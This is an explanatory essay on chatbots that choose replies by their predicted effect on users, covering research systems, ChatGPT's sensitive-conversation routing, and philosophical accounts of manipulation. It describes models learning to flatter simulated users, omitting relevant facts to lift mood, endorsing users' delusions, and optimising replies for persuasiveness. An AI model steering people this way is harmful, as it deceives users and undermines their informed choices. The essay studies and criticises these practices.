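# When does choosing an AI's replies by their predicted effect on the user become manipulation?

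## What does it mean to choose a reply by its predicted effect?

A chatbot built on a large language model can answer the same message in many ways, and some systems generate several possible replies before sending one. They usually choose by features of the text, such as accuracy or politeness, or by predicting how human raters would grade it. *Effect-based selection* means choosing among possible replies at least partly by predicting how each will change the user, such as whether she will feel calmer, change her mind, or be better off in half a year.

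Choosing replies by their predicted effect appeals to critics of current chatbot training, most of which relies on short-term signals such as which of two replies a person prefers on reading them. The title of *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) refers to a narrow focus on such preferences at the expense of later consequences. *Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) argues that providers should offer at least one opt-in mode optimized for long-term wellbeing, because with relationships and hard decisions the answer a user wants to hear is often not the one that serves her best. Following this advice requires estimating what a reply will do to the person reading it, and the same estimate makes it possible to steer her. Whether such steering is care, tact, paternalism or manipulation, and whether it needs her consent, are moral questions that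 can't be settled by predicting its effects.

### How the selection works

The procedure has three steps. The system first produces a *candidate set*, the possible replies among which it will choose, usually by running the language model several times on the same conversation. It then forecasts the *user state* that would follow each candidate, where user state means whatever the system forecasts about the person, such as mood, symptoms, beliefs or preferences. Finally it turns each forecast into a score and sends the reply with the best one. In symbols:

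$$\text{reply}^{*}=\arg\max_{y\in Y}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,U(\text{next user state})\mid \text{conversation},\,y\,\big]$$

Here $y$ is one candidate reply and $Y$ is the set of candidates. The next user state is the person's condition after she has read $y$, and $U$ scores that condition as a single number, with higher numbers better. Nobody can know the next state in advance, so the system uses the expected value $\mathbb{E}$, which is the average of $U$ over all possible next states, weighted by their probabilities. The vertical bar means "given", since those probabilities depend on the conversation so far and on the reply. The arg max selects the candidate with the highest average.

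Systems differ in what the state includes. *EIBench* (2026), a benchmark for emotion management, uses a *simulated user*, a language model that plays a person and reports how a reply made that person feel. It tracks two numbers, anger and trust, and a reply normally moves them by no more than eight points. *EmoHarbor* (2026) gives its simulated user a richer state, made up of the person's appraisal of the situation, emotions and goals for the conversation. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, forecast changes in political opinion. At each turn, their system generated at least 12 replies and sent the one that a trained predictor rated most persuasive. The formula describes this system as well as it describes a counseling chatbot, and it has no term for the user's own good unless someone writes one into $U$.

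A forecast can also be one ingredient among several, hence "at least partly" in the definition. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Multi-turn Emotional Support Dialogue Generation with Lookahead Strategy Planning*, had a system choose among ways of comforting a distressed person, such as asking a question or reflecting her feelings back to her. It picked the strategy $s$ with the highest value of

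$$F(s)=g(s)+\lambda\,h(s)$$

where $g$ is a score based on the conversation so far, $h$ is the relief from distress that the system expects some turns later, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the forecast. At $\lambda=0$ the expected relief plays no part. Any positive value makes the choice effect-based to some degree.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes best-of-N sampling, in which a system generates N replies and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. The system is selecting for quality if the reward predicts how a rater would grade the text, and by effect if it predicts what the text will do to its reader. The distinction blurs when the grades come from users, because a thumbs-up partly reflects how the reply made them feel. The survey's main warning about best-of-N is that a larger N makes it easier to find replies that score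 highly because of the predictor's errors. When a system selects by effect, these are replies whose effect on the user it has overestimated.

### A novelist about to resign

This example and its numbers are invented. A user sends a chatbot the first chapter of her novel, says she will resign from her job on Monday to write full time, and asks what the chatbot thinks. The chatbot has four candidate replies, and every sentence in them is true. For each reply, it predicts her mood right after reading and her wellbeing in six months, both scored out of 100.

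| Reply | What it does | Mood right after | Wellbeing in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Gives the chapter's weaknesses and the usual income from first novels, then its strengths | 35 | 60 |
| B | Gives only the strengths | 80 | 45 |
| C | Has the same content as A, with the strengths first | 55 | 62 |
| D | Gives no opinion and asks questions designed to make her postpone resigning | 65 | 68 |

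The system sends B if $U$ is mood right after reading, and D if $U$ is wellbeing in six months, a measure on which B scores lowest. A developer could blend the two measures, giving mood a weight of $w$ and six-month wellbeing a weight of $1-w$. D then scores $68-3w$ and B scores $45+35w$, so the system sends D until mood carries about 61 percent of the weight, and B above that. At no weight does it send A or C, the only replies that give her the full assessment she asked for.

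A and C contain the same information, but C scores 20 points higher on mood and 2 higher on wellbeing purely because of the order. D leads C by only six points on the six-month measure, so a system that had overrated D by seven would be sending the wrong reply by its own standard. The scores are also averages, which don't show the range of possible outcomes. B's 45 could stand for a one-in-four chance of a flourishing career at 90 and a three-in-four chance of a bad half-year at 30. The formula treats that gamble the same as a certain 45, though the novelist, who is about to take it, might not.

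### Mood and wellbeing

Six-month forecasts are hard to learn. As Anderson and colleagues point out, feedback becomes sparse and noisy as the horizon grows, and training comes to rely on whatever signal is plentiful. Developers therefore tend to fall back on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure, such as a mood score for wellbeing. How well a mood score tracks wellbeing depends partly on what wellbeing is, which philosophers disagree about.

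The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* sets out the three usual theories of wellbeing. Hedonists hold that a person's wellbeing consists in the greatest balance of pleasure over pain. Desire theorists hold that it consists in getting what she wants. Objective list theorists hold that her life is made better by certain goods, such as knowledge and friendship, that do not reduce to pleasure or satisfied desire. Robert Nozick's thought experiment of the experience machine shows how the theories differ. The machine could give someone the lifelong experience of writing a great novel while she writes nothing. She would have all the pleasure, but her desire to write the novel would go unfulfilled.

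A mood score measures at most wellbeing as hedonists understand it, and only a small part of that, because hedonists count the pleasures of a whole life and the score covers one evening. Reply B scores well by keeping the novelist ignorant of her chapter's weaknesses. If she wants to write a good book, B may set her back on the desire theory. If knowledge is on the list, B also leaves her worse off in that respect on the list theory. Psychological accounts also treat mood as only part of wellbeing. Denton and colleagues, for example, place it under affective wellbeing, one of four facets alongside cognitive capacity, social health, and identity and agency.

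The six-month number also depends on what counts as good for the user. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a list theorist may include autonomy, or living one's own life in an informed and reflective way, among the goods. A score that counted autonomy might take points off D for postponing her decision without telling her anything about her chapter, while a score based on contentment questionnaires probably would not.

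### Rules that resemble it

Much of what chatbots do to protect users doesn't involve predicting how a reply will affect them. A content rule, such as never advising anyone to resign without savings, limits what a reply may contain no matter who reads it. Anderson and colleagues describe current assistants in roughly this way, as doing what the user asks by default unless a safety rule applies.

Other safeguards respond to a state the system has already detected. If the novelist wrote that she was suicidal, a system could detect this and give her a crisis line number. Xia, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *PsychēChat*, list automated detection of suicidal thoughts among earlier work on counseling chatbots, and their own system adds a forecast. In one version, it drafts a reply, predicts how the person might react, and redrafts until it finds no remaining risk. It then stops, so it uses the forecast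 to reject risky drafts rather than to search for the best one.

People who write fixed rules also have effects in mind. The crisis-line rule exists because someone expects the number to help. But they made that forecast once, for everybody, and the rule they wrote can be inspected. The test for whether a system is selecting by effect is to change only the forecast, keeping the candidate replies and the user's present state the same, and see whether the system sends a different reply.

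### Where the forecast acts

In the novelist's case, the forecast happens at the moment of reply. Either the chatbot or a separate component may make it. A *wellbeing layer* is a component that checks, redirects or rewrites a chatbot's replies to improve the user's predicted wellbeing.

Predicted effects can also shape replies earlier, during training. *RLVER* (2025) used a simulated user's emotion score, which runs from 0 to 100 and changes after every reply, as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method that makes rewarded behavior more frequent. A chatbot trained this way need not forecast anything when the novelist writes to it, because it already tends to give the kind of reply that raised the score in training. An engineer inspecting the finished chatbot might find no set of candidate replies and no table of numbers.

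The candidates in the formula can also be models instead of replies, which is called routing. For example, a system might predict that the novelist would fare better with a more cautious model and hand her conversation to it.

In each case, the system can raise its score by changing the user. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) call this an incentive to influence people, and note that a system may have the incentive without acting on it. They also observe that long horizons give more room for manipulation, because a recommender system cannot make someone addicted in a single step but might over many. Judging replies by their results in six months corrects the shortsightedness of a mood score, but a system that plans a series of replies toward those results has far more opportunity to steer the user.

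### Names for influence

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines rational persuasion as trying to influence someone by offering reasons that she can think about and evaluate. Kiener's *Coercion* defines coercion as using force or threats to control a person's actions. *Manipulation* is influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually think wrong. Its exact definition is disputed, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) shows, and some influences that fit this rough description, such as dressing up for a job interview, seem harmless.

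A *nudge* changes how options are presented in a way that predictably alters choices without removing any option. The standard example is a cafeteria that puts the healthier food at eye level. *Paternalism* means interfering with people or steering them for their own good without their agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* includes the example of a teacher who is less than honest in telling a student that he has little philosophical ability. Reply B does something similar for the novelist.

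None of the four replies coerces her, because none contains a threat. A offers her reasons and looks like persuasion. C offers the same reasons in an order the system picked for its effect on her, which resembles a nudge. D is meant to benefit her but works toward an outcome she has not asked for, so it may be paternalistic, and also manipulative if she mistakes its questions for curiosity. These labels also depend on whether she knows the system ranks its replies this way, what she would say if she found out, and whether she agreed to it beforehand, none of which the table shows. If she had asked the chatbot last month to slow her down before any big decision, D would be doing what she wanted.

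## Which systems already do this, and how?

The systems that come closest to choosing replies for the user's own good are research prototypes, and their builders have tested them almost entirely on simulated users. Among public products, a prominent example is ChatGPT, where OpenAI began routing sensitive messages in September 2025 to a different model from the one the user picked. All of these systems estimate something about the user, but some estimate only her current state and not how a reply would change it.

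### EmoGuard

In *EmoAgent*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4o play patients with depression, delusions or psychosis and talk to chatbots playing four popular fictional characters on Character.AI. Each simulated patient filled in a symptom questionnaire before and after the conversation. Averaged over the characters, depression scores rose in 34 percent of conversations in one chat style and 45 percent in the other. Delusion scores rose in more than 90 percent of conversations in both styles.

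EmoGuard sits between the user and a chatbot character to reduce harm to the user's wellbeing. After every three turns, it reviews the chat in four steps. An Emotion Watcher looks for distress and frustration in the user's messages, and a Thought Refiner looks for fallacies, biases and contradictions in the user's thinking. A Dialog Guide suggests how the character could answer constructively. A Manager then condenses these findings and suggestions into brief advice for the chatbot, which writes its next replies in character.

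If the novelist were talking to such a character about quitting her job, the Thought Refiner might flag her hope of living on the income from a first novel as a flawed assumption. The character would then question her plan in its usual voice, and she would not be able to tell from the conversation that another program had prompted the question.

EmoGuard also learns from outcomes. After a full round of simulated conversations, it collects those in which a patient's depression score rose by three points or more. A language model playing a psychologist identifies what in the chat contributed to the increase, such as destabilizing phrasing, and the system adds these findings to the modules' instructions.

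Qiu and colleagues ran their main test with two characters, a domineering chief executive and a "Possessive Demon", in the chat styles where these characters had done marked harm. On the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, which runs from 0 to 27, a rise of five points or more counts as clinically significant. Without EmoGuard, 9.4 percent of simulated patients worsened by that much with the executive and 4.2 percent with the demon, but none did with EmoGuard.

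It is hard to know how much of this is due to EmoGuard. An earlier table in the same paper gives unguarded rates of 29.2 and 8.3 percent for the same two characters and styles, and the main text does not explain why these differ from the later rates. The earlier figures come from 24 conversations per character, so they represent seven bad conversations for one character and two for the other. The later test must have used a different number of conversations, because no whole number out of 24 gives 9.4 percent. The executive's unguarded rate differed by about 20 points between the two measurements, which is twice the improvement in the later test. The later test also compared EmoGuard only with unguarded characters, so a single standing instruction to be gentler might have done as well.

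The questionnaire is a doubtful proxy here too. The PHQ-9 covers symptoms over the past two weeks, but the simulated patient answers it right after a ten-round chat, so it has no two-week period to report on.

### PsychēChat

The counseling system that Xia and colleagues built follows emotion-focused therapy, which treats emotions as the main thing to work on. One component identifies the client's current emotion, traces how it has shifted during the session and stores the analysis for later turns. A second, the counselor component, drafts a reply. A third simulates the client and writes three possible responses to the draft, which may be normal, silent, overly sentimental or explosively angry. It uses only the conversation so far, with no background profile of the client. A fourth evaluates each response. If any response fails, the draft fails, and the counselor component gets suggestions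 and tries again until a draft passes.

The judging component looks for signs of self-harm or violence, but it is also instructed to check whether the reply could make the client's emotions worse. Honest bad news could fail that check, since only the judging model's discretion distinguishes a dangerous reply from a disappointing one. Suppose the system drafted reply A, which opens with the weaknesses of the novelist's chapter, and one of the three simulated novelists went silent. The system might return the draft for revision with advice on soothing her, and the result might be closer to reply C.

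Predicted feelings also shape the training data. Xia and colleagues used a language model to play both counselor and client, and kept a dialogue only if the client ended with no negative emotion and had reached at least one goal. They trained two small models on the 1,003 dialogues that remained. This filter would have removed a session that left a grieving client still sad, even if the counselor had handled it well. The researchers also instructed the counselor that its most important task was to give emotional value in every turn, so that the client would feel comfortable, supported or helped.

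Xia and colleagues also trained a version that does all of this in a single stretch of written reasoning, which cut response time by 62.7 percent. It proposes several candidate replies, predicts reactions to them, and then writes the final reply. This is closer to choosing from a set of candidates than the draft-and-check version is.

In tests with a simulated user whose mood score runs from 0 to 100, the draft-and-check version raised one of the small models from 48.7 to 78.0. The forecasting component contributed little to that gain. When Xia and colleagues removed it from the process that generated the training dialogues, the score fell only from 78.6 to 77.1, and the share of conversations that reached the top of the mood scale rose from 38 to 54 percent. Removing the emotion tracker lowered the score further, to 72.9. The forecast did make results slightly more consistent across scenarios.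 Three clinical psychologists rated the full system safer than two rival counseling models, at 4.4 out of 5 against about 3.8 and 3.9, but all three were co-authors of the study.

The mood score depends heavily on which language model plays the user. The same trained counselor model scored 33 with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the user, 78 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 86 with GPT-5.1-mini. Changing the simulated user could also change which counselor scored higher. The faster version of PsychēChat beat Qwen2.5, the ordinary model it was built on, by 69.6 to 37.1 with Gemini as the user, but lost by 81.9 to 78.1 with GPT-5.1-mini. A system that picks replies by such a forecast could therefore pick different replies for the same person if its developers changed the forecasting model.

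### RLVER and the SAGE simulator

*RLVER*, the work of a team at Tencent, takes its training reward from a simulator called SAGE, short for Sentient Agent as a Judge. SAGE gives each simulated user a personality, a backstory, a goal for the conversation and a hidden intention. After every reply, the language model that runs the simulator works out how the reply would make this person feel, adjusts her emotion score, and writes her next message to match. The conversation ends after ten turns at most, or sooner if her goal is met or the score collapses. The chatbot then receives the reward

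$$r=\frac{e_T}{100}$$

where $e_T$ is the emotion score, out of 100, after the final turn $T$.

The Tencent team calls this reward verifiable because the simulator derives each change in the score through explicit reasoning steps that a person can read. Those steps let people check how the simulator reached its score, but not whether a real person would feel the same. The reward reflects whether the replies were true or useful only to the extent that the simulated user reacts to that.

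The prompt told the model that it was chatting with a friend, and that its goal was to improve the friend's mood or bring the two of them closer. These are different goals, because the novelist might feel closer to a chatbot that always took her side without being any better off. A company could also want users to feel close to its chatbot for its own reasons.

Training raised the score of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, from 13.3 to 79.2 on the SAGE benchmark. The strongest model in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 82.4. The share of conversations that ended with the simulated user's mood near the bottom of the scale fell from 76 percent to 9 percent. The trained model's score on a mathematics test dropped slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6.

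During training, praise became much more common in the model's replies, and expressions of deep empathy rose more than eightfold in the best-scoring version. Advice stayed rare, but the advice it still gave went from lowering the emotion score to raising it, which suggests that the model had learned when a simulated user would welcome advice. On a scale from −5 (solving problems) to +5 (empathy), the model moved from −4.5 to about +4.

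The team reads this as a shift from shallow solutions to genuine empathy. The results could equally mean that the model learned what one simulator rewards, because the same language model, DeepSeek-V3, played the user in both training and testing. The team also built a harder simulator, which provides a partial check. Its users were more reserved and went along with fewer of the chatbot's strategies, and the trained model's score fell from 79.2 to 59.6. In support of the simulator, the team cites earlier findings that its scores track an established questionnaire about the quality of helping relationships. Tests with real people are still needed to show whether they respond as the simulated users do.

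The worry in the novelist's case is that this training favors something like reply B. The strategies the team counted as praise included praising a person's qualities, positive thoughts and actions, and a writer about to stake her income on a book offers plenty to praise in each.

### Knowing how someone feels

A chatbot can also learn to read its users better without anyone choosing its replies by their effects. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Mind2Dialogue*, start from the observation that training data rarely shows what a well-informed helper would say, because nobody recorded what the users in it were thinking. They therefore simulate users whose mental state they can see. The state covers values and background, which change slowly, along with passing moods and concerns and a running record of trust in the assistant. An assistant called the Oracle sees this state and writes its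 reply $a_t$ according to

$$a_t\sim\pi_{\text{oracle}}(\cdot\mid p,\,s_t,\,H_t)$$

where $p$ is the user's profile, $s_t$ is her state at turn $t$, $H_t$ is the conversation so far, and $\pi_{\text{oracle}}$ is the Oracle's way of turning these into a reply. A smaller model then trains on the Oracle's replies without ever seeing $s_t$, so it has to pick up the user's unspoken concerns from the conversation alone.

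The formula includes the simulated user's present state but not her future one. The simulator updates her state after each reply, but only to continue the story, and nobody scores the change or uses it to choose between replies. Wang and colleagues found that training on this material raised three small models' scores by 26.6 to 40.9 points on a test of following users' preferences. On a separate test of predicting what characters in a story believe and will do, two of the models improved and the third, OLMo, got worse by 7 to 8 points. Following a person's preferences and reasoning about her mind are evidently separate skills, and choosing replies by their predicted effect requires both. To choose replies that way with this system, a developer would only have to add a score for the simulated user's next state.

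Recognizing a user's condition also doesn't guarantee a suitable reply. *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 30 simulated people whose profiles drew on 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions. Six language models held 4,200 conversations with them, each 16 turns long, with distress rising toward the end. Each person had two matched versions, one with distress alone and one with the same distress tied to a delusion, such as a belief in a spiritual mission.

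When asked to assess the user, the models recognized her distress almost as often in the delusional conversations (88 to 99 percent of final turns) as in the ordinary ones (94 to 100 percent). But their replies to her differed greatly between the two versions. OLMo pointed the user toward professional or other support in 37 percent of its replies during the self-harm phase of the ordinary conversations, and in 8 percent during that phase of the delusional ones. Two commercial models, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did not show this failure. Fewer than 5 percent of their replies endorsed a delusion, compared with 41 to 61 percent for the four open models.

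Aquilina and colleagues then tried to fix the open models by having them write an assessment before each reply. Assessing distress made the models less likely to enable harm overall, but not in delusional conversations. Endorsement of delusions fell significantly only when a model first assessed whether the user was delusional and then wrote a recommendation for how to respond. This method depends on an accurate assessment, but OLMo missed 80 percent of the delusional messages, and Llama-3.1-8B wrongly flagged as delusional 62 percent of the messages that showed only distress.

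Their results also suggest a problem with rewarding replies that improve a user's mood. In the delusional conversations, 73 to 81 percent of the open models' emotionally validating replies also endorsed the delusion or enabled harm. A person who believes she has a divine mission may feel much better when a chatbot agrees with her, and a reward like the one in *RLVER* would be high for that reply if the simulated user reacted the same way.

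### Forecasting and reacting

Only two of the research systems, PsychēChat and RLVER, would give a different reply if nothing but the forecast changed, and RLVER would do so only during training.

| System | What it estimates | Where the estimate acts | Does it select by forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsychēChat | The client's possible reactions to a draft | On each reply before sending | Yes, mainly to reject drafts |
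| RLVER | The simulated user's mood after each reply | In training | Yes, but only in training |
| EmoGuard | Present distress and faulty reasoning | In advice to the chatbot every three turns | No, though simulated outcomes shape its instructions |
| Mind2Dialogue | A simulated user's present beliefs, goals and mood | In the writing of training replies | No |
| Lost in Delusion | Present distress or delusion | In an assessment before each reply | No |

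EmoGuard is the least clear case. Its modules respond to what the user has already written, and none of them compares possible replies, although Qiu and colleagues describe it as predicting potential harm. The system uses the simulated patients' later symptoms only when it revises its instructions between rounds.

A system that only reacts can still steer people. The character that questions the novelist's plan on EmoGuard's advice may influence her as much as one that had compared four replies, even though it does not search for the wording that would move her most.

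### ChatGPT's routing of sensitive conversations

Around the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI introduced a *router*, a component that decides which model answers a message. The launch also removed older models. Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, reported that users were mourning models that had served them as therapists, friends and romantic partners.

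On September 2, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that the router would soon also send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a *reasoning model*, which works through a problem at length before answering. This would happen "regardless of which model a person first selected". OpenAI said that in its tests such models followed safety guidelines more consistently and better resisted attempts to get around them.

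Later that month, users noticed that some of their messages were going to a model they had not chosen. One of them, lex-au, dates the discovery to September 27 in *Analysis of a Previously Undisclosed Safety Router in OpenAI's GPT Models* and alleges that ChatGPT was silently sending prompts to an undocumented model, "gpt-5-chat-safety", without users' consent. Lex-au contrasts this with OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise eleven days earlier to treat adult users like adults.

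Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, replied the next day in a statement that the software developer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog (Willison, 2025). Turley confirmed that OpenAI had started testing a safety routing system. He wrote that when a conversation touched on sensitive and emotional topics, ChatGPT might switch to a reasoning model or to a version of GPT-5 designed for such contexts. The switch was temporary and applied message by message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked.

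This left two things in dispute. The first was which messages would be rerouted. The news site The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had first presented the routing as a safeguard for acute distress, whereas Turley's description covered any sensitive or emotional topic. Heise's *ChatGPT changes model for sensitive topics* noted that it was also unclear how sensitive a topic had to be. The novelist is not in acute distress, but giving up a job to write is an emotional subject, so under the broader description her message might have gone to the more cautious model.

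Users also objected to the lack of notice and choice. Nield reports in *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* that users could not turn the routing off and had little sign of when it happened. One subscriber complained of "silent overrides" and called the model menu "basically UI theater". Nield compared this to watching television with the parental controls locked on in a house without children. In the OpenAI forum thread *GPT model switching and lock to "restricted version of GPT‑5" without consent?*, a paying user asked for an opt-out or a way to lock a chat to GPT-4o.

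OpenAI had announced the practice on its website almost four weeks earlier, so the claim that the company had hidden it goes too far. But a user can't learn from a general announcement that a particular reply comes from another model. *Covert influence* is influence that a person is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. A user could find out about the switch by asking ChatGPT, but one who hadn't read about the router had no reason to ask, so for her the switch was covert in practice.

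The argument for routing was that it would prevent serious harm. Heise linked routing to US lawsuits alleging, among other things, that ChatGPT had offered to help a teenager write a suicide note. Simulations by Aquilina and colleagues offer some indirect support for the argument, because the choice of model predicted safety better than any other factor, and telling a weaker model to assess distress first did not make it as safe as a stronger one.

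OpenAI kept the routing but changed the model it led to. By October, according to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), it was sending sensitive parts of conversations to the faster GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected a non-reasoning model or the automatic setting. The company had updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3 with help from more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update reduced replies that fell short of the company's desired behavior by 65 to 80 percent. That figure measures conformity to OpenAI's own standard for a good reply, which may or may not match how the replies affected users.

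OpenAI says the router responds to signs in the conversation by passing the message to a model chosen in advance. The company presumably expects that model to do users more good, but its description doesn't mention predicting how a particular user would respond to each model. The routing is therefore more like the crisis-line rule than effect-based selection, although, unlike a crisis line, it overrides a choice the user has made.

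### Late 2026

OpenAI retired the models at the center of the dispute, GPT-5 Instant and GPT-5 Thinking, from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, according to its *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT*. Users now choose among newer models, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes. If ChatGPT still routes sensitive messages, it must send them to different models.

OpenAI's decision to retire GPT-4o early in 2026 set off another protest, under the hashtag #keep4o, from users who found its successors cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) compared GPT-4o with two later OpenAI models in 14 emotionally difficult scenarios in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*. An automated judge scored all three between 8.7 and 8.8 out of 10 for empathy. The newest model, GPT-5-mini, scored higher than GPT-4o at detecting crises (9.2 against 8.4) but was worse at holding back risky advice. In a scenario about a minor who self-harms,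 GPT-4o's crisis detection score fell to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never dropped below 7.8.

Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behavior for a loss of empathy. But all three models scored close to 9, so the judge may not have been sensitive enough to detect what users had noticed. The crisis scores do give OpenAI a reason to move vulnerable people off GPT-4o, regardless of what those people preferred.

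OpenAI has since extended its protections for younger users with ChatGPT for Teens, announced on August 18, 2026, which is meant to notify parents of dangerous chats and behave less like a friend. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, updated in October, rated the product an unacceptable risk. Testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen accounts linked to a parent, and no alert went out. Some other protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual roleplay.

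Keeman and Keeman report that Character.AI, the platform whose characters Qiu and colleagues had tested, banned all users under 18 in October 2025, after lawsuits alleged that its chatbots had contributed to teenagers' suicides. An age ban doesn't require the platform to estimate users' moods, but it does nothing for adults in similar distress.

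## What makes an influence manipulative?

Much of the anger over ChatGPT's routing arose because users could not see when a different model had answered them. On one influential view, secrecy makes an influence manipulative. Other philosophers define manipulation by trickery or pressure instead, and some doubt that any definition will work.

To compare their accounts on the novelist's case, we will assume that she doesn't know the chatbot ranks replies by their predicted effects. We will also assume that the chatbot's developer knows what each reply leaves out and wants the reply to have its predicted effect, which sets aside a dispute about whether manipulation requires intention.

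### Getting around reason

According to Cohen's *An Elusive Concept* (2025), the most popular idea is that manipulation either bypasses or subverts a person's rational decision-making. Taken literally, "bypasses" describes hypnosis, or subliminal advertising as people imagine it, where a flashed message makes someone buy a drink without thinking. Few everyday tactics work like that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation opens with ten ways one person might get another to change her plans, including charm, exaggeration, guilt trips and nagging, and none of them bypasses her deliberation entirely.

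A looser reading, on which any influence other than giving reasons is manipulative, is too broad. It would include Cohen's example of smiling at a clerk in the hope of better service. Todd (2013), in *Manipulation*, gives the example of a man who wears cologne on a date, hoping that his date will feel attracted to him. He is not inviting her to reflect on his choice of scent, but few people would call this manipulation.

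Todd suggests two reasons why the cologne seems innocent. The man relies on general facts about people rather than special knowledge of his date's psychology. She also knows that people try to be attractive on dates, so she can be on her guard. Both reasons may be missing when a chatbot selects replies by their effect. It may be predicting how a particular user will react to a particular wording, without any established custom that would lead the user to expect it.

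Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decisions by exploiting that person's vulnerabilities as a decision-maker. Some of these vulnerabilities are biases that nearly everyone has, such as giving too much weight to the first number mentioned in a negotiation. Others are personal, such as a particular fear or hope. Deception is one way to hide an influence, but a manipulator can also play on desires and emotions without creating a false belief. Persuasion and coercion are open, so their targets usually know what is happening, whereas people who discover that they have been manipulated feel played.

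Guilt trips and nagging are the standard counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who nags her parents for a new phone is open about both the nagging and what she wants, and people still call it manipulative. Susser and colleagues suspect that in such cases the manipulator has usually tried to hide the strategy and failed. They argue that once the target sees what is going on, she can take it into account like any other influence, so strictly speaking the manipulator has only attempted to manipulate her.

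This reply works for a flatterer whose flattery is too obvious, but not for the teenager, who never tried to hide anything. Noggle (1996) also points out in *Manipulative Actions* that a tactic may work even when a person is well aware that someone is tempting her or playing on her emotions. Other philosophers hold that what manipulators hide is the intention behind the influence, rather than the influence itself. Radim Belohrad, for example, holds that manipulators always project intentions different from their real ones. The teenager is a problem for this view too, since her parents know exactly what she intends.

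Some of the replies to the novelist are still clear cases under the hidden-influence view. Reply A influences her openly, stating the chapter's weaknesses and the usual income from first novels before the strengths. Reply B gives only the strengths. She can see the praise, but not that the system left out the weaknesses because omitting them would lift her mood, and a writer's hunger for praise is a plausible vulnerability. She could ask about weaknesses, but she has little reason to after hearing only praise. Reply D gives no opinion and asks questions designed to make her postpone resigning. Its aim is hidden as long as she takes the questions for curiosity, and if it works by stirring up self-doubt, it probably exploits a vulnerability too.

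Reply C, which has the same content as A but puts the strengths first, is harder to judge. Susser and colleagues sort nudges by whether they are hidden and whether they exploit a bias or correct one. They don't consider nutrition labels manipulative, because the labels prompt shoppers to think. They say a cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level is plausibly manipulative, though its benefits might justify it. The writer can easily see C's order, but not the reason for it. C corrects a distortion if reading the weaknesses first would leave her too upset to take in the strengths, but exploits one if she gives too much weight to first impressions.

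A developer needs a better defense of C than that every assessment has to put something first. Defenders of nudges often argue this way, and the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a counterexample. Jones is on a crowded subway, where he is bound to bump into other passengers, and he uses this to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just as it closes. Jones couldn't avoid bumping into people, but that doesn't excuse him for choosing to push his rival off the train.

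### Leading someone astray

Some philosophers define manipulation as trickery. Their favorite example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who uses mostly hints and irrelevant facts to persuade Othello that his wife Desdemona is unfaithful. In Noggle's early version of this account, people try to keep their beliefs, desires and emotions in line with certain ideals, and a manipulator tries to make them fall short.

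Each kind of mental state has its own ideals:

- Beliefs should be true, and a person should attend to all and only the true beliefs that are relevant to her situation.
- Desires should match what she believes she has most reason to do.
- Emotions should rest on true beliefs and suit the situation, and they should make facts stand out only as much as those facts matter.

The ideal of relevance explains how someone can manipulate with true statements. They can distract with a true but irrelevant fact or mislead by leaving out a relevant one. In one of Noggle's cases, a charity collects for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes to overhead, including large salaries for its administrators. Every sentence of the appeal could be true, but a donor would still lack the fact that matters most in deciding whether to give.

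Reply B works the same way. The novelist is about to give up her income and has asked for an opinion of her chapter, so its weaknesses are relevant, and B deliberately leaves them out. B also makes her emotions fall short. It leaves her in a far better mood than A would, but only because she believes the chapter has no serious faults. That mood may also make her less likely to look for problems, because emotions steer attention. If she had asked only which passages to read aloud at a party, the weaknesses would have been irrelevant and B would have been an honest answer.

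Noggle judges whether an influence is manipulative by what the influencer believes to be ideal for the other person, for two reasons. First, lying works the same way, since someone who says something false but sincerely believes it isn't lying. Second, at least the influencer can then always tell whether the act is manipulative, which would be impossible if the test were an objective standard that nobody could be sure of. Some later trickery theorists, such as Jason Hanna, prefer an objective standard.

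Noggle's choice has an awkward consequence, which a colleague raised with the example of a sincere advertiser. On this account, a man who uses emotional imagery to sell a car does not manipulate anyone if he truly believes the car will make its owner young and attractive. Noggle accepts this and adds that the advertiser may be doing wrong in some other way. For the same reason, a developer who honestly thought that early drafts deserve only encouragement would not be manipulating the novelist with B. Strictly, neither would a developer who simply maximized mood scores and never considered what the novelist needed to know. Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* would count this second developer as manipulative, because it defines manipulation as negligent influence, in which the influencer doesn't choose a method for its power to reveal reasons.

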